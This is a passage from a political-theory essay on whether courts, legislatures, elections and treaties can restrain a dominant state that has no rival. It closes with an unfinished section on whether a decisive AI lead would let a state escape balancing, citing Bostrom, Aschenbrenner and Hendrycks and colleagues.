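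Carter and Kramer's view is the most favourable to an alliance leader. Suppose a small country has a 2 per cent chance each year of being attacked by a hostile neighbour. It joins an alliance, which cuts that chance to 0.2 per cent but adds a 0.1 per cent chance that the leader will coerce it. Its risk of attack or coercion falls from 2 per cent to 0.3 per cent, so on their view joining has made it freer. Pettit could also approve of the choice, since the neighbour now has less power over the country. But he would say that the country has a complaint about its position under the leader, and that this complaint would be no weaker if the chance of coercion were below 0.1 per cent.

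### Kolodny's alternative

Niko Kolodny thinks that domination does not correctly explain what is wrong even with slavery. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* (2025), he calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns. One is that people should be safe from invasion, and the other is that nobody should rank beneath anyone else in a social hierarchy. On this view, a kindly master's slave is still his inferior, even though the master has not invaded his life.

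Kolodny also holds that only individual people can be one another's inferiors. Vesk therefore cannot be Norland's inferior, but its islanders may still have a complaint. Pettit quotes Kolodny's remark that the state, without its robes and badges, is "other people". Kolodny thinks that giving citizens an equal opportunity to influence officials helps stop officials from being their superiors. By the same reasoning, a fisherman in Vesk can complain that a voter in Norland has some say over Vesk's harbour while the fisherman has none.

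According to Pettit, Kolodny objects less to a hierarchy if it is brief, limited in scope, easy to leave or governed by egalitarian rules. This favours an alliance whose members join freely. A NATO member may leave on a year's notice, and when France withdrew from NATO's military command in 1966, the American troops based there left. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, Soviet forces overthrew its government within days.

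But a country that leaves an alliance is freed from its obligations but is still subject to the leader's power, and a country next to a hostile state may not be able to leave safely. Pettit treats limits that a state accepts by treaty differently from limits that others impose on it. That makes the alliance's rules acceptable, but it does not cover what the leader could do outside them, because no member agreed to that by joining.

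Pettit's main reply to Kolodny uses Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If Nora's problem were only that she ranked beneath her husband, it would be enough for Torvald to treat her well and regret the power the law gave him, even though he could still use that power the next day. The reply is even stronger for states, because a leading state may stop behaving modestly after its next election. Kolodny's account helps explain why people resent a leading state's arrogance, but it too readily treats courtesy as a remedy.

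### Danger and domination

Domination and danger are separate, and a state can face less of one and more of the other. Suppose Norland has a one in a thousand chance each year of attacking Vesk, which no other state would defend. Another island, Orrin, lies between two rival powers. Each would defend it against the other, but there is a one in fifty chance each year that they will go to war and devastate it. Orrin is less dominated than Vesk but in 20 times as much danger. Many people in Orrin would gladly trade places with people in Vesk, so the wrong of domination does not by itself show that a balanced world would be better.

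A century of good conduct by Norland would be a reason to think it less dangerous, but it would not show that Norland had stopped dominating Vesk, because the kindly master also has a perfect record and still dominates those under him. To end the domination, Norland would have to make interference impossible for itself or harmful to its own interests, for example by accepting the rulings of a court that could constrain it.

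The islanders' complaint does not mean that Norland is to blame. Pettit points out that people can have a just complaint when nobody has done anything wrong. A worker whose skills become useless because of a new technology can complain to the state, which did not cause the problem but can help. Norland may have become dominant only because its economy grew or its last rival collapsed. But it is the state best placed to change the relationship. If it could bind itself without giving up too much and refused, the islanders would have a reason to blame it, even if it never sent a ship.

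## Republican security theory and domestic institutions as a substitute for balancing

To end the islanders' complaint, Norland would have to bind itself, and governments usually do that through constitutions and treaties. The American political scientist Daniel Deudney built his "republican security theory" on this idea in *Bounding Power* (2007). The theory draws on some of the same early authors as Pettit's work, but it is about how people stay safe from violence.

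### Anarchy and hierarchy as dangers

Deudney holds that people are insecure wherever nothing restrains those who could use violence against them. This is true under anarchy, where nobody can stop a neighbour from attacking, and under extreme hierarchy, where nobody can stop the one ruler who commands everybody. Deudney thinks the two extremes are "fundamentally alike", because a government can threaten people's lives as severely as anarchy can. In 1937 and 1938, in peacetime, the Soviet government executed nearly 700,000 of its own people. Realists since Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, have tended to see a strong ruler as the cure for anarchy.

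The danger of anarchy depends on technology. Deudney uses "violence interdependence" for the amount of violent harm people can do to one another. He calls intense violence interdependence without a common authority a "first anarchy" and considers it incompatible with security. An army that marches 20 kilometres a day needs 25 days to reach a capital 500 kilometres away, so the defenders have time to prepare or negotiate. A nuclear missile can cross 10,000 kilometres in about half an hour. The area in which people cannot live safely without a common authority has therefore grown from the ancient city to the nation and now to the planet.

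By this reasoning, a dominant state exposes its neighbours to both extremes. No common authority protects them from it now, and if it chose to rule them, they would live under a government they could not restrain.

Deudney's remedy is mutual restraint, which he calls "negarchy", an arrangement in which no party can act alone and none has authority over the others. Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, writes that restraints on violence may come from the material setting, such as a sea or a lack of advanced weapons, or people may have to build them. As technology removes the natural restraints, institutions have to supply more of the restraint.

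### The American union before 1861

Deudney's main historical example is the United States between the adoption of its constitution and the Civil War. He calls this arrangement the Philadelphian system. Scholars contrast it with the Westphalian system, in which sovereign states rely on their own monopoly of violence to survive in anarchy (Craninckx, 2023).

In the 1780s the thirteen American states shared a Congress that could not tax them, repay foreign creditors or remove British troops from the Northwest. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for a stronger union in the *Federalist*, a set of newspaper essays. The University of Louisville's guide to the essays, *On the Defects in the Articles of Confederation*, describes their warning of "impending anarchy". In the eighth essay, Hamilton argued that anarchy among the states would produce despotism within them, because separate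 states would fight, and each would then keep a standing army and strengthen its executive. To be safer, he wrote, people become willing "to run the risk of being less free".

The Anti-Federalists, who opposed the constitution, feared that the union itself would become the despot. They argued that its power to raise armies guaranteed tyranny, and Publius answered them in six essays, according to another University of Louisville guide. Hamilton replied that the states and the federal government would each stand ready to resist the other's abuses. Madison calculated that a country could support a standing army of at most one-hundredth of its people, which in America meant 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that the state militias could oppose it with nearly half a million armed citizens.

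The constitution that the states adopted restrained both levels of government. States could no longer make treaties, and they needed the consent of Congress to keep troops in peacetime. The Supreme Court judged disputes between them. But the states kept their militias, and in 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 men in a country of 31 million people. Deudney concludes that the union was neither a state, since it had no monopoly on legitimate violence, nor a system of states, since its members had too little autonomy.

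The American union shows that states can leave anarchy without submitting to a single ruler. It is weaker evidence that institutions can restrain a member much stronger than the rest, because it had no such member. Virginia, the largest, had about a fifth of the population in 1790, 10 of the 65 seats in the first House of Representatives, and the same two senators as Delaware. The larger division was between slave and free states, and for decades Congress kept their numbers roughly equal. After 1850 the free states outnumbered the slave states, and in 1860 Abraham Lincoln won the presidency without carrying a single slave state. Eleven slave states then seceded to protect slavery, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 soldiers. The institutions that had held the two sides together therefore failed soon after one side became able to dominate.

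The restraints on federal power also helped keep nearly four million people enslaved, because Congress had no power to end slavery inside the states. The enslaved lived under the extreme hierarchy that the union was supposed to prevent.

### How a victor binds itself

*In Our Own Image*, published in *The National Interest*, treats the union of 1789 and the system that linked the United States with the other industrial democracies after 1945 as two versions of one American system. In the later version, the United States was far stronger than the other members. G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001), a study of the settlements that followed great wars, explains why they accepted it.

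Ikenberry says that the winner of a great war gains a windfall of power and has three choices. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build an order that they willingly support. To build such an order, it has to persuade weaker states that it will neither dominate nor abandon them. It does this partly by joining alliances and organisations that are hard to leave and that constrain its conduct. Such institutions, in his phrase, "limit the returns to power". A party that loses an election accepts the result because the winner cannot abolish the next one, and Ikenberry thinks weak states will accept a leader's advantage on similar terms.

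He thinks democracies can bind themselves more convincingly because their politics are open. Foreign governments can watch a democracy argue over its policy, which he calls transparency, and they have "voice opportunities", or chances to influence decisions. An allied ambassador in Washington, unlike one in Stalin's Moscow, can learn from a congressional hearing what the president intends and then lobby the senators who oppose it.

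Ikenberry compares three settlements. In 1815 Britain wanted a general guarantee of security, but it failed because undemocratic governments could not make binding commitments. The eccentric personal diplomacy of Tsar Alexander I of Russia was the clearest example. In 1919 a bargain was within reach, and Ikenberry blames its failure largely on Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor American diplomacy. After 1945 the United States was much stronger and its main partners were democracies. Between 1944 and 1951 it led the creation of the Bretton Woods institutions, the United Nations, NATO and its alliance with Japan.

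A strong state gives up short-term gains in this bargain, so it needs a reason to accept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a victor will dominate for ten years and then face equals for twenty. If it bullies the others, it gains 8 a year while it dominates and 2 a year afterwards, or 120 in all. If it accepts rules that will still protect it when it is weaker, it gains 6 a year throughout, or 180, so it does better by binding itself. But if its dominance will last the full thirty years, it gains 240 by bullying. With these numbers, it does better by binding itself only if its dominance will last less than twenty years.

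Ikenberry argues that a larger lead makes the bargain easier to reach, because the leader has more to offer and the others have more to fear. The example suggests that a longer-lasting lead makes the bargain less attractive to the leader. A state that expects never to lose its lead has the least reason to bind itself, even though its neighbours then have the most reason to want it to.

Ikenberry admits that the United States tried to lock others into the new institutions while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". He also admits that the Cold War makes the effect of the institutions hard to judge, because fear of the Soviet Union held the allies together anyway. He therefore gives weight to what happened afterwards. The alliances survived even though, as Ikenberry (2002) notes in *America Unrivaled*, the American economy grew by 27 per cent between 1990 and 1998, against 15 per cent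 for the European Union and 9 per cent for Japan.

This shows that the allies wanted to stay, but perhaps only because American power was too great to oppose, as Wohlforth thought, or because it did not threaten them, as Walt thought. NATO's survival is also weak evidence that it restrained Washington. To judge whether it did, one would have to find things that Washington wanted to do but gave up because of its allies.

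### The substitution thesis

Liberals who draw on this work often defend what may be called the substitution thesis. It holds that domestic institutions and treaties can restrain a state without a rival well enough that others have no more to fear from it than from a similar state with one. The thesis can be true even if the dominant state can still do harm.

A rival can protect weaker countries by making attacks on them riskier, by exposing the stronger state's errors, and by giving them influence, because each side worries that they will join the other. The table compares these protections with what domestic institutions can do.

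| | Raises the cost of aggression | Exposes errors | Gives the weak a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival power | Fights back or arms the victim | Defeats bad plans, and criticises them in public | Weak states can threaten to change sides |
| Court | Can punish officials who break the law | Examines evidence, but only on legal questions | Only if it lets foreigners sue |
| Legislature | Can refuse money | The opposition questions ministers | Foreigners can lobby but not vote |
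| Election | Leaders may lose office | Challengers look for mistakes | Only through voters who care about foreigners |
| Treaty | The state may lose allies, trade or bases | Partners can object in advance | A seat, and sometimes a vote |

Domestic institutions are best at exposing errors. Before Norland's ships closed the ports of Vesk, one member of parliament could have asked what the islanders would eat. A rival's warning would probably have come with a threat, and patriotic Norlanders would have dismissed it. Germany and Japan gave up the myths that Snyder describes only after rivals had destroyed their armies. Correcting those myths through timely questions in parliament would have caused far less suffering. But a parliament may believe the same myths as the government. In the sixty-third *Federalist* essay, Madison advised Americans to pay attention to the opinion of other nations,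 because passion or a momentary interest might warp their own representatives' judgement.

A rival state can deter a government that is determined to act and has the full support of its people, but domestic institutions have a harder time doing so. Courts and legislatures have no troops, so they depend on officials and soldiers to obey them. They can impose serious consequences for an illegal war on a president who fears prosecution or defeat at the polls, but a popular president with a friendly majority may face none.

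Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) treaty, Antigua and Barbuda had the same right as the European Union to challenge the United States, but the harm the United States risked by ignoring a ruling depended on the strength of the country that had won it. In 2003 the Union and other governments won a case against American steel tariffs. The Union threatened duties on about $2 billion of American goods, and President Bush dropped the tariffs within weeks. Antigua, a Caribbean country with fewer than 100,000 people, also won a case, over American limits on internet gambling. The WTO allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which is trivial to an economy the size of America's. A decade later the two governments had still not settled.

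### Citizens and foreigners

One objection to the substitution thesis is that domestic checks are accountable to citizens, and foreigners have no vote. In 2020 the US Supreme Court said that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the constitution. The Court has given foreigners more protection in places that the United States controls, as in 2008, when it let prisoners at Guantánamo Bay challenge their detention.

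Deudney's own example, the American union, supports this objection because it protected Delaware from Virginia but did very little for people outside it. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in the territory of the Cherokee, a Native American nation. Nobody made Georgia comply, and in 1838 federal soldiers drove the Cherokee west on a march that killed thousands.

Ikenberry can answer that foreigners can influence an open government without having a vote, because such governments are easy to lobby. Polish and Czech leaders had admirers in Congress and emigrant voters in Milwaukee when they asked to join NATO, but Panama had neither when the United States invaded it in 1989. This influence goes mostly to countries with money, friends or emigrant voters, and those countries are often in the least danger.

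Glaser (2019) makes a related criticism, arguing that theories of the American-led order focus on relations among its members. The Soviet Union never belonged to NATO, and China now faces American alliances that it cannot join. An institution that binds the United States to Japan gives China no seat or vote, so it may reassure Japan while still alarming China.

Ikenberry thinks institutions can also reassure outsiders. In his view, Soviet leaders let a united Germany join NATO partly because they saw that Western institutions made the West less likely to take advantage of them. That may have helped, but the Soviet economy was failing and its leaders had few alternatives. Even if the institutions reassured Moscow in 1990, they did not prevent NATO's later enlargement, which alienated Moscow.

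Deudney's theory implies that if domestic checks protect only members, the people in danger should become members. *Bounding Power* argues that security now requires a mutually restraining world government, because nuclear weapons have made everybody on earth vulnerable to everybody else. His theory therefore doesn't support the view that a well-run dominant state is safe as it is. He shares the realists' worry about unchecked power but wants common institutions, rather than a rival state, to check it.

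How the world could reach such a government is much less clear. Inoguchi asks how it could do so without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy, which the theory sets out to avoid. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that the early American union could work internationally. One reason for doubt is that the thirteen states that bound one another in 1789 were roughly comparable in strength, whereas today the United States, China or Russia would have to accept limits that weaker countries could not force on it.

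### Outside threats and dispersed arms

Another objection is that domestic institutions may depend on the rivals they are meant to replace. Fear of the European empires on their borders helped persuade Americans to accept the union. Kupchan and Trubowitz think the Soviet threat imposed some discipline on American politics. If so, the loss of a rival could remove the external check and also weaken the domestic ones.

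But Hamilton argued in Federalist No. 8 that constant danger strengthens executives and armies at the expense of liberty. He thought Britain had kept its liberty partly because it was an island and needed only a small army at home. By his argument, a state without rivals should find it easier to keep its government in check, provided it doesn't look for new enemies. The Anti-Federalists doubted that it would resist the temptation. As the Alexander Hamilton Society's *1776* summarises their case, the ancient republics had ruined themselves by pursuing empire. Neither side can point to a general rule, because threats seem both to unite citizens behind their government and to give it more power over them.

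Dispersed arms are a more serious difficulty. Madison relied on half a million armed citizens to outfight a federal army. The American armed forces now have about 1.3 million people on active duty, roughly 0.4 per cent of the population and well below the 1 per cent that Madison thought possible. But their weapons have changed. In 1788 the two sides would have carried much the same muskets, whereas a militia with rifles could not face today's aircraft and tanks. *Federalist 29*, a modern commentary on Hamilton's essay of that number, holds that technology only sped up a shift that had already begun, and notes that the Anti-Federalists had no confidence that the states could hold out in the long run.

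Deudney expects material restraints to disappear as technology changes, and argues that people must then build other restraints. This is reasonable, and free government plainly doesn't require armed citizens. Costa Rica abolished its army after its 1948 civil war and has held regular elections since. But Costa Rica's government has no army to turn on its people. In a heavily armed state, courts and elections would have to restrain great military power with no comparable force behind them, so they would depend on soldiers refusing unlawful orders.

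### Whether the strong can leave

The remaining objection concerns treaties. Glaser argues that a powerful state cannot effectively limit its ability to use force when the stakes are high enough. If Norland promised in a treaty never to close Vesk's ports, its navy would still be able to close them. When Nixon abandoned the Bretton Woods rules in 1971, he showed that a leading state could also break its economic commitments.

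A strong state can also stay in an institution and disable it. The United States blocked appointments to the WTO's appeals body until, in December 2019, it had too few judges to hear cases. The United States remained a member and kept many of the benefits, but a country that lost a case could avoid the ruling by filing an appeal that could not be heard.

Ikenberry replies that leaving an institution becomes harder over time, because companies, armies and ministries organise their work around it and each loses something if it collapses. He thinks relations among the industrial democracies had become so dense that cheating hardly mattered. Glaser accepts part of this. In the short run, he writes, a member can obey the rules or break them but cannot easily create new ones, because such arrangements take time and wealth to build. In the long run, a sufficiently powerful state may be able to revise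 them. Other countries thus gain some years to prepare for the leader's change of mind. Those years help a great deal if they can use them to arm or find allies, but by definition their preparations could not stop a state with unbalanced power.

Ikenberry noted in 2002 that the new Bush administration could walk away from treaties on climate change, germ weapons and the International Criminal Court and face fewer consequences than its partners. He asked whether American restraint was built into the country's political system, where individual leaders could not easily undo it, or depended on officials' day-to-day choices. *Reflections on After Victory* (2019) revisits the book's arguments after the Iraq War and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the postwar order. He has conceded that his first claims about the order's continuity after 1989 were too strong.

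Some liberals would stop relying on one leader. Dalmia, in *Never Again Should a Sole Superpower Anchor the Liberal International Order*, proposes a confederation of liberal democracies on several continents. If the other members could carry on without the largest, it would lose more by leaving and they would lose less. But the confederation would restrain its strongest member partly through the others' combined power, so it would be a partial return to balancing by peaceful means.

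## How well domestic institutions have restrained the use of force

No confederation of democracies exists yet, so a dominant state's neighbours depend mostly on its own voters, courts and legislature to restrain it. Two centuries of wars give some evidence on whether the substitution thesis is right.

### Kant's reluctant voters

Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* that republics will hesitate to go to war because their citizens must consent to it. Those citizens would have to fight, pay for the war, repair the damage and carry the debt. By contrast, he wrote, a ruler who treats the state as his property gives up none of "the pleasures of his table, the chase, his country houses", so he can start a war for trivial reasons. Kant used "republic" to mean a representative government whose executive is separate from its legislature.

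Kant's argument that citizens will restrain their government works only if the government must ask them and the war would hurt them. When a state fights a much weaker one, few of its citizens fight, and nearly all the damage is in the other country. Their position becomes more like that of Kant's monarch. Kant saw part of this danger and wanted states to abolish standing armies and stop borrowing for war, because easy credit made war too easy. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and has relied on a professional army since. Congress cut taxes two months after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the government borrowed to pay for the war. The American armed forces had spent over $47 billion by late October on the war with Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026, according to *Backing Trump, US Senate Republicans block Iran war resolution* (2026). That is about $140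 for each American.

In *Democratic Militarism* (2014), Jonathan Caverley argues that democracies can become more aggressive when war costs the average voter little. If an army relies on expensive machines instead of conscripts, richer taxpayers pay for most of the machines, so the average voter has a reason to favour larger armed forces and more wars against weak opponents.

Kant's argument also implies that republics should be cautious towards everyone, since a war against a dictatorship can burden their citizens as much as a war against a democracy. But Waltz reports that Michael Doyle, the political scientist who revived Kant's idea in the 1980s, found that democracies fight at least their share of wars against other kinds of state, though they rarely fight one another.

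### Peace between democracies

Scholars call the absence of wars between democracies the democratic peace. How impressive it is depends on how many such wars one would expect by chance. Suppose the world has 45 states, 12 of them democracies. Of the 990 pairs of states, 66 are pairs of democracies. If three pairs at random go to war in a year, there is an 81 per cent chance that none of them is a pair of democracies. David Spiro made an argument of this kind in 1994 and found that the absence of such wars was statistically significant in hardly any period except the First World War.

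Bruce Russett, a defender of the democratic peace, replied that cutting the record into such small pieces would hide almost any pattern. In the example, the chance of going 20 years without a war between democracies is under 2 per cent if each year is independent of the last, but real years are not, because wars and alliances often continue from one year to the next. Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa (1995) found that democracies were significantly less likely to fight one another only after 1945, when most of them were allies against the Soviet Union.

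Layne studied four crises in which democracies nearly fought: two between Britain and the United States (1861 and 1895–96), Fashoda in 1898, and the French occupation of Germany's Ruhr district in 1923. He argued that in each case one side gave way because it was weaker or had another enemy to worry about. Waltz agrees, arguing that Britain and France could hardly have fought over Fashoda with Germany in the background. If they are right, rivals supplied some of the restraint that liberals credit to democracy, and that restraint would disappear in a world without rivals. The peace among Britain, France and Germany since the Soviet collapse counts against this, although American power over all three may help explain that peace.

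Waltz also doubts that anyone can define a democracy without looking at whom it fights. Some American scholars had admired imperial Germany as a modern democratic state, with honest elections and a legislature that controlled the budget. After August 1914, few people in Britain, France or the United States thought Germany had been a real democracy.

His objection about weak democracies matters more for unbalanced power. He cites the Dominican Republic and Chile as examples of elected governments that Washington removed without a war. He is wrong about the Dominican case, because Dominican officers had already overthrown the elected president, Juan Bosch, in 1963, and the American troops who landed in 1965 helped prevent Bosch's supporters from restoring him. But the case still fits his point. The usual statistics count only wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths, so they leave out this landing.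 They also leave out the CIA's part in the coups against Mohammad Mossadegh in Iran in 1953 and Jacobo Árbenz in Guatemala in 1954, both of whom had come to power constitutionally. Washington kept its role in these coups secret, so American voters had no chance to object.

Democracies have therefore been much better at avoiding wars with one another than at leaving one another's governments alone. On this evidence, a strong democracy such as France has little to fear from the United States, but small democracies have had more to fear when their voters chose governments it disliked.

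### Choosing wars they expect to win

Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued in *Democracies at War* (2002) that voters restrain leaders largely by punishing defeat, so elected leaders start wars only when victory looks very likely. They compared the results of wars between states since 1816, leaving out draws.

| Government | Wars won when it started them | Wars won when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 93% | 63% |
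| Dictatorship | 60% | 34% |
| Mixed | 58% | 40% |

The figure of 93 per cent comes from only about 15 wars. When Alexander Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?*, added draws and separated states that were attacked from states that joined a war later, democracies no longer had a statistically significant advantage. Voters can also push a leader into a bad war. Downes points to President Lyndon Johnson, who escalated the war in Vietnam despite doubting that he could win it, because he feared that losing South Vietnam would ruin his programme at home.

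Even if Reiter and Stam are right, fear of defeat gives little protection to a much weaker country. Suppose an elected leader will start a war only with at least a 90 per cent chance of victory, while a dictator will accept 60 per cent. Each is considering attacking five small countries armed by a rival power, and the chances of defeating them are 95, 85, 75, 65 and 55 per cent. The elected leader could attack one of them and the dictator four. If the rival collapses and every chance rises above 90 per cent, fear of defeat stops neither leader from attacking all five, though the elected leader may still have better reasons to refrain, such as conscience or the law.

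The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows another weakness in domestic restraint. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks, as their commanders had expected. They then fought insurgents for more than eight years, and nearly 4,500 American service members died. Leaders of the world's strongest state will seldom hesitate to go to war if they ask only whether they can beat the enemy's army. They need to know what will happen afterwards, and military superiority is little help in predicting that.

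Clifton Morgan and Sally Campbell (1991) studied disputes since 1816 and found some sign that constraints on leaders made major powers less likely to go to war, but they did not find the same for minor powers. This gives liberals some evidence that domestic checks can work in strong states. But the major powers in the study all had rivals, and a major power is not necessarily much stronger than its opponent. A direct test would compare how one democracy treats equals and much weaker states, both when it has a rival and when it doesn't. Only the United States since 1991 could supply the cases without a rival.

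### What Congress changes

Scholars have measured a legislature's effect on the use of force most closely in the United States. In *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force*, Howell and Pevehouse counted how often presidents used force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000. Presidents began fewer major operations when their own party was weaker in Congress, but the balance of parties made no detectable difference to minor operations. In a later book, *While Dangers Gather*, they found that the balance mattered most when the operation was large and the place was of little strategic importance.

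Foreign governments may be responsible for part of this pattern. If they expect a president whose domestic plans are stuck in Congress to look for successes abroad, they may avoid provoking him, which would give him fewer occasions to use force. The number of operations would then fall even if Congress did not restrain him.

In *After the Rubicon* (2010), Douglas Kriner found that American military operations tended to be shorter when the opposition party was stronger in Congress, and when members held critical hearings or voted to limit the president. These actions seldom forced a president to stop, but they made continuing more politically damaging and gave the enemy reason to think that the Americans would leave.

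Presidents often deny that Congress can limit them by law. In *Separation of Powers in War* (2015), Kriner recounts that Congress refused in September 2001 to authorise force against all future terrorism and aggression. John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer, then advised President Bush that Congress could not narrow his power to respond to the emergency.

Presidents can launch small operations without Congress partly because of how government lawyers define war. They hold that a president may act alone unless an operation amounts to a "war". Anderson (2026) explains in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that they take this to mean long and substantial fighting that typically exposes American personnel to significant risk. Risk to people in the other country does not count. The Obama administration used similar reasoning when it bombed Libya in 2011. According to the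 National Constitution Center, it said that its actions were not "hostilities" requiring congressional approval. These definitions require less involvement from Congress when the country being attacked is less able to defend itself.

Members of Congress also have political reasons to stay out of decisions to use force. Many prefer to wait and then praise or criticise the president depending on how an operation goes, according to WBHM's *Why Congress rarely pushes back when presidents deploy military force*. This leaves the president with most of the blame for a failure. *Defeat is an orphan*, an article on war powers, treats this expected blame as a constraint in itself. The prospect of blame should discourage a president from starting a long and difficult war without a vote, but it matters much less if he expects a quick success.

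Casualties can also restrain the use of force by reducing public support for a war. John Mueller found in 1973 that in both Korea and Vietnam, support fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties grew tenfold. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, no Americans died in combat, so casualties caused little opposition. But a weak opponent can sometimes turn the public against an operation by killing only a few soldiers, if the public sees little at stake, as Americans did in Somalia. After Somali militiamen killed 18 American soldiers in Mogadishu in October 1993, Congress set a date after which it would no longer fund the operation, and the troops went home.

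The war powers votes of 2025 and 2026 are a recent test of these findings. In October 2025 the Senate voted 51 to 48 against limiting President Trump's strikes on alleged drug boats, according to The American Conservative's *Senate Effort to Curtail Trump’s Venezuela Strikes Fails*, and a month later it refused to bar an attack on Venezuela. Congress did not vote on the war with Iran before it began. On 23 June 2026 the Senate joined the House in directing Trump to end that war, the first time such a measure had passed both chambers, according to CBS News' *Senate adopts House-passed Iran resolution in symbolic rebuke of Trump* (2026). Only four Republican senators supported it. Trump ignored it, and Republican senators changed course the next day after he berated them at a private lunch, according to WFTV's *Senate Republicans block latest Democratic effort to end the war in Iran*. In November,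 after the Republicans had lost the midterm elections and when only 31 per cent of Americans approved of the war, the Senate defeated another resolution by 51 votes to 48. The president's party controlled both chambers throughout, so Howell and Pevehouse's results would predict little restraint. Democrats take control in January 2027, which will be a harder test of whether Congress can end a war. By early December some of them wanted to cut off funding for the war, but others were hesitating, according to Common Dreams' *Critics Warn Against Democrats Feigning Opposition to Trump’s Iran War* (2026).

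The war became unpopular mainly because of high fuel prices. Thirteen American service members had died by June, far fewer than in Iraq, according to East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026). But a fifth of the world's petroleum had passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, and Iran can obstruct the strait. In September the Republican leader in the Senate spoke of "voter fatigue" with high petrol and diesel prices, as CBS News' *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support* reported. Much of the pressure that American voters put on their government therefore came from Iran's ability to raise their fuel prices, which most weak countries lack.

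Congress can also restrain the use of force more slowly, through its control of money. In 2019 it failed to override Trump's veto of a measure to end American involvement in Yemen's civil war, but Anderson notes that it later wrote some limits into defence bills he needed to sign. In 1973 it cut off funds for fighting in Indochina, though by then more than 58,000 Americans had died there and nearly all the troops had left.

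Legislators may also use these powers to keep a president from reducing military commitments abroad. The news site Lebanon24, summarising an analysis from the American website *War on the Rocks*, reports that Congress has hindered withdrawals from Afghanistan, Syria, South Korea and Germany. According to the analysis, Congress tolerates presidents who exceed their authority to further American dominance and resists those who seem to abandon it. If so, the limits Congress places on the president do not restrain the country's use of power.

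### Dictatorships and colonies

Domestic checks have protected weak non-democracies less than they have protected other democracies. The United States did not fight an established democracy in any of the four wars Monteiro counted after 1991. The belief that keeps democracies from fighting one another can also encourage them to fight other states. Waltz argues that a liberal public can become readier for war against a dictatorship because it comes to think that defeating such governments and making them democratic is the way to secure peace.

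Colonies had even less protection, and most colonial wars do not appear in the statistics on the democratic peace, which cover wars between recognised states. After taking the Philippines from Spain, the United States went to war in 1899 with Filipinos who wanted independence. About 4,200 Americans and 20,000 Filipino fighters died, and as many as 200,000 civilians died of violence, hunger and disease. American voters could object in 1900, when the Democratic candidate, William Jennings Bryan, campaigned against imperialism. President William McKinley beat him by a wider margin than in 1896, though a strong economy helped. Congress set a date for independence in 1934, partly because American farmers wanted protection from Philippine sugar.

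Britain's Parliament once tried to hold a colonial ruler to account. The House of Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the former governor-general of Bengal, for extortion and misrule. His trial before the House of Lords opened in 1788 and lasted seven years, and the Lords acquitted him.

French voters eventually ended a colonial war. From 1954 France sent conscripts to fight the independence movement in Algeria, and about 25,000 French soldiers died. In a referendum in January 1961, about 75 per cent of voters supported self-determination for Algeria, which became independent the next year, after hundreds of thousands of Algerians had died. Gil Merom, in *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), argues that democracies lose such wars because many educated citizens will accept neither the casualties nor the brutality that winning would require. The Algerian war is the best evidence that a domestic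 check can protect a much weaker people, since French newspapers and intellectuals attacked the army's use of torture as well as its losses. A state that fights with volunteers and drones would spare its citizens most of the casualties, so it would have to stop only if they objected to what it was doing to others.

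## Whether a decisive AI lead would make a state impossible to balance

Filipinos, Algerians and Iranians could all harm a much stronger state that attacked them, if only by killing its soldiers or raising the price of its fuel. A state far enough ahead in artificial intelligence might never suffer such harm. It might also escape the main outside check on the United States today, the ability of Russia and China to destroy American cities. Its power would then be unbalanced in the strict sense.

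Such a lead may be possible without being likely, and governments may go to war over it merely because they believe in it.

### From Bostrom to *Superintelligence Strategy*

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He asked what the first project to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, could do with its lead. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the advantage depends on what everyone else has, so weapons that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 would not be enough now. Dominating the world may also be much harder than destroying it, so a state might be able to ruin every other country without being able to rule them.

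Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that once AI systems do AI research themselves, a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and vastly superhuman ones. He thought the leading country's military advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He wanted the United States to build superintelligence first, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of the technology.

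In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agreed that superintelligence could give a state an enormous advantage. They compared the only state to have it with the conquistadors who defeated the Aztecs. But they expected rival states to sabotage any project that came close to it. The comparison also leaves out that Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 after smallpox had killed many of its defenders, and with the help of tens of thousands of the Aztecs' neighbours, who could have balanced against him instead.

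Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes two ways a lead in AI might become dominance. The leader might acquire a wonder weapon that disables enemy defences and command systems, or its economy might grow so fast that the distribution of power shifts in its favour. A rival could respond to either by building its own AI, finding allies, stealing the leader's technology, attacking it, or relying on nuclear weapons.

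### Building a rival AI

China is already trying to build AI that matches America's. Such an effort fails if the gap widens faster than the rival can close it, or if the leader can use its advantage to stop the rival before it catches up. Amadori and colleagues explain that some people expect the gap to widen because, once AI systems can do most AI research, each generation will help build a better one. The state that reaches this point first would then pull away, even if it began only slightly ahead.

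The table shows how many times more capable the leader would be than a lagging rival if AI capability, however one measures it, doubled every four months, and if it doubled every seven months.

| Rival's lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |
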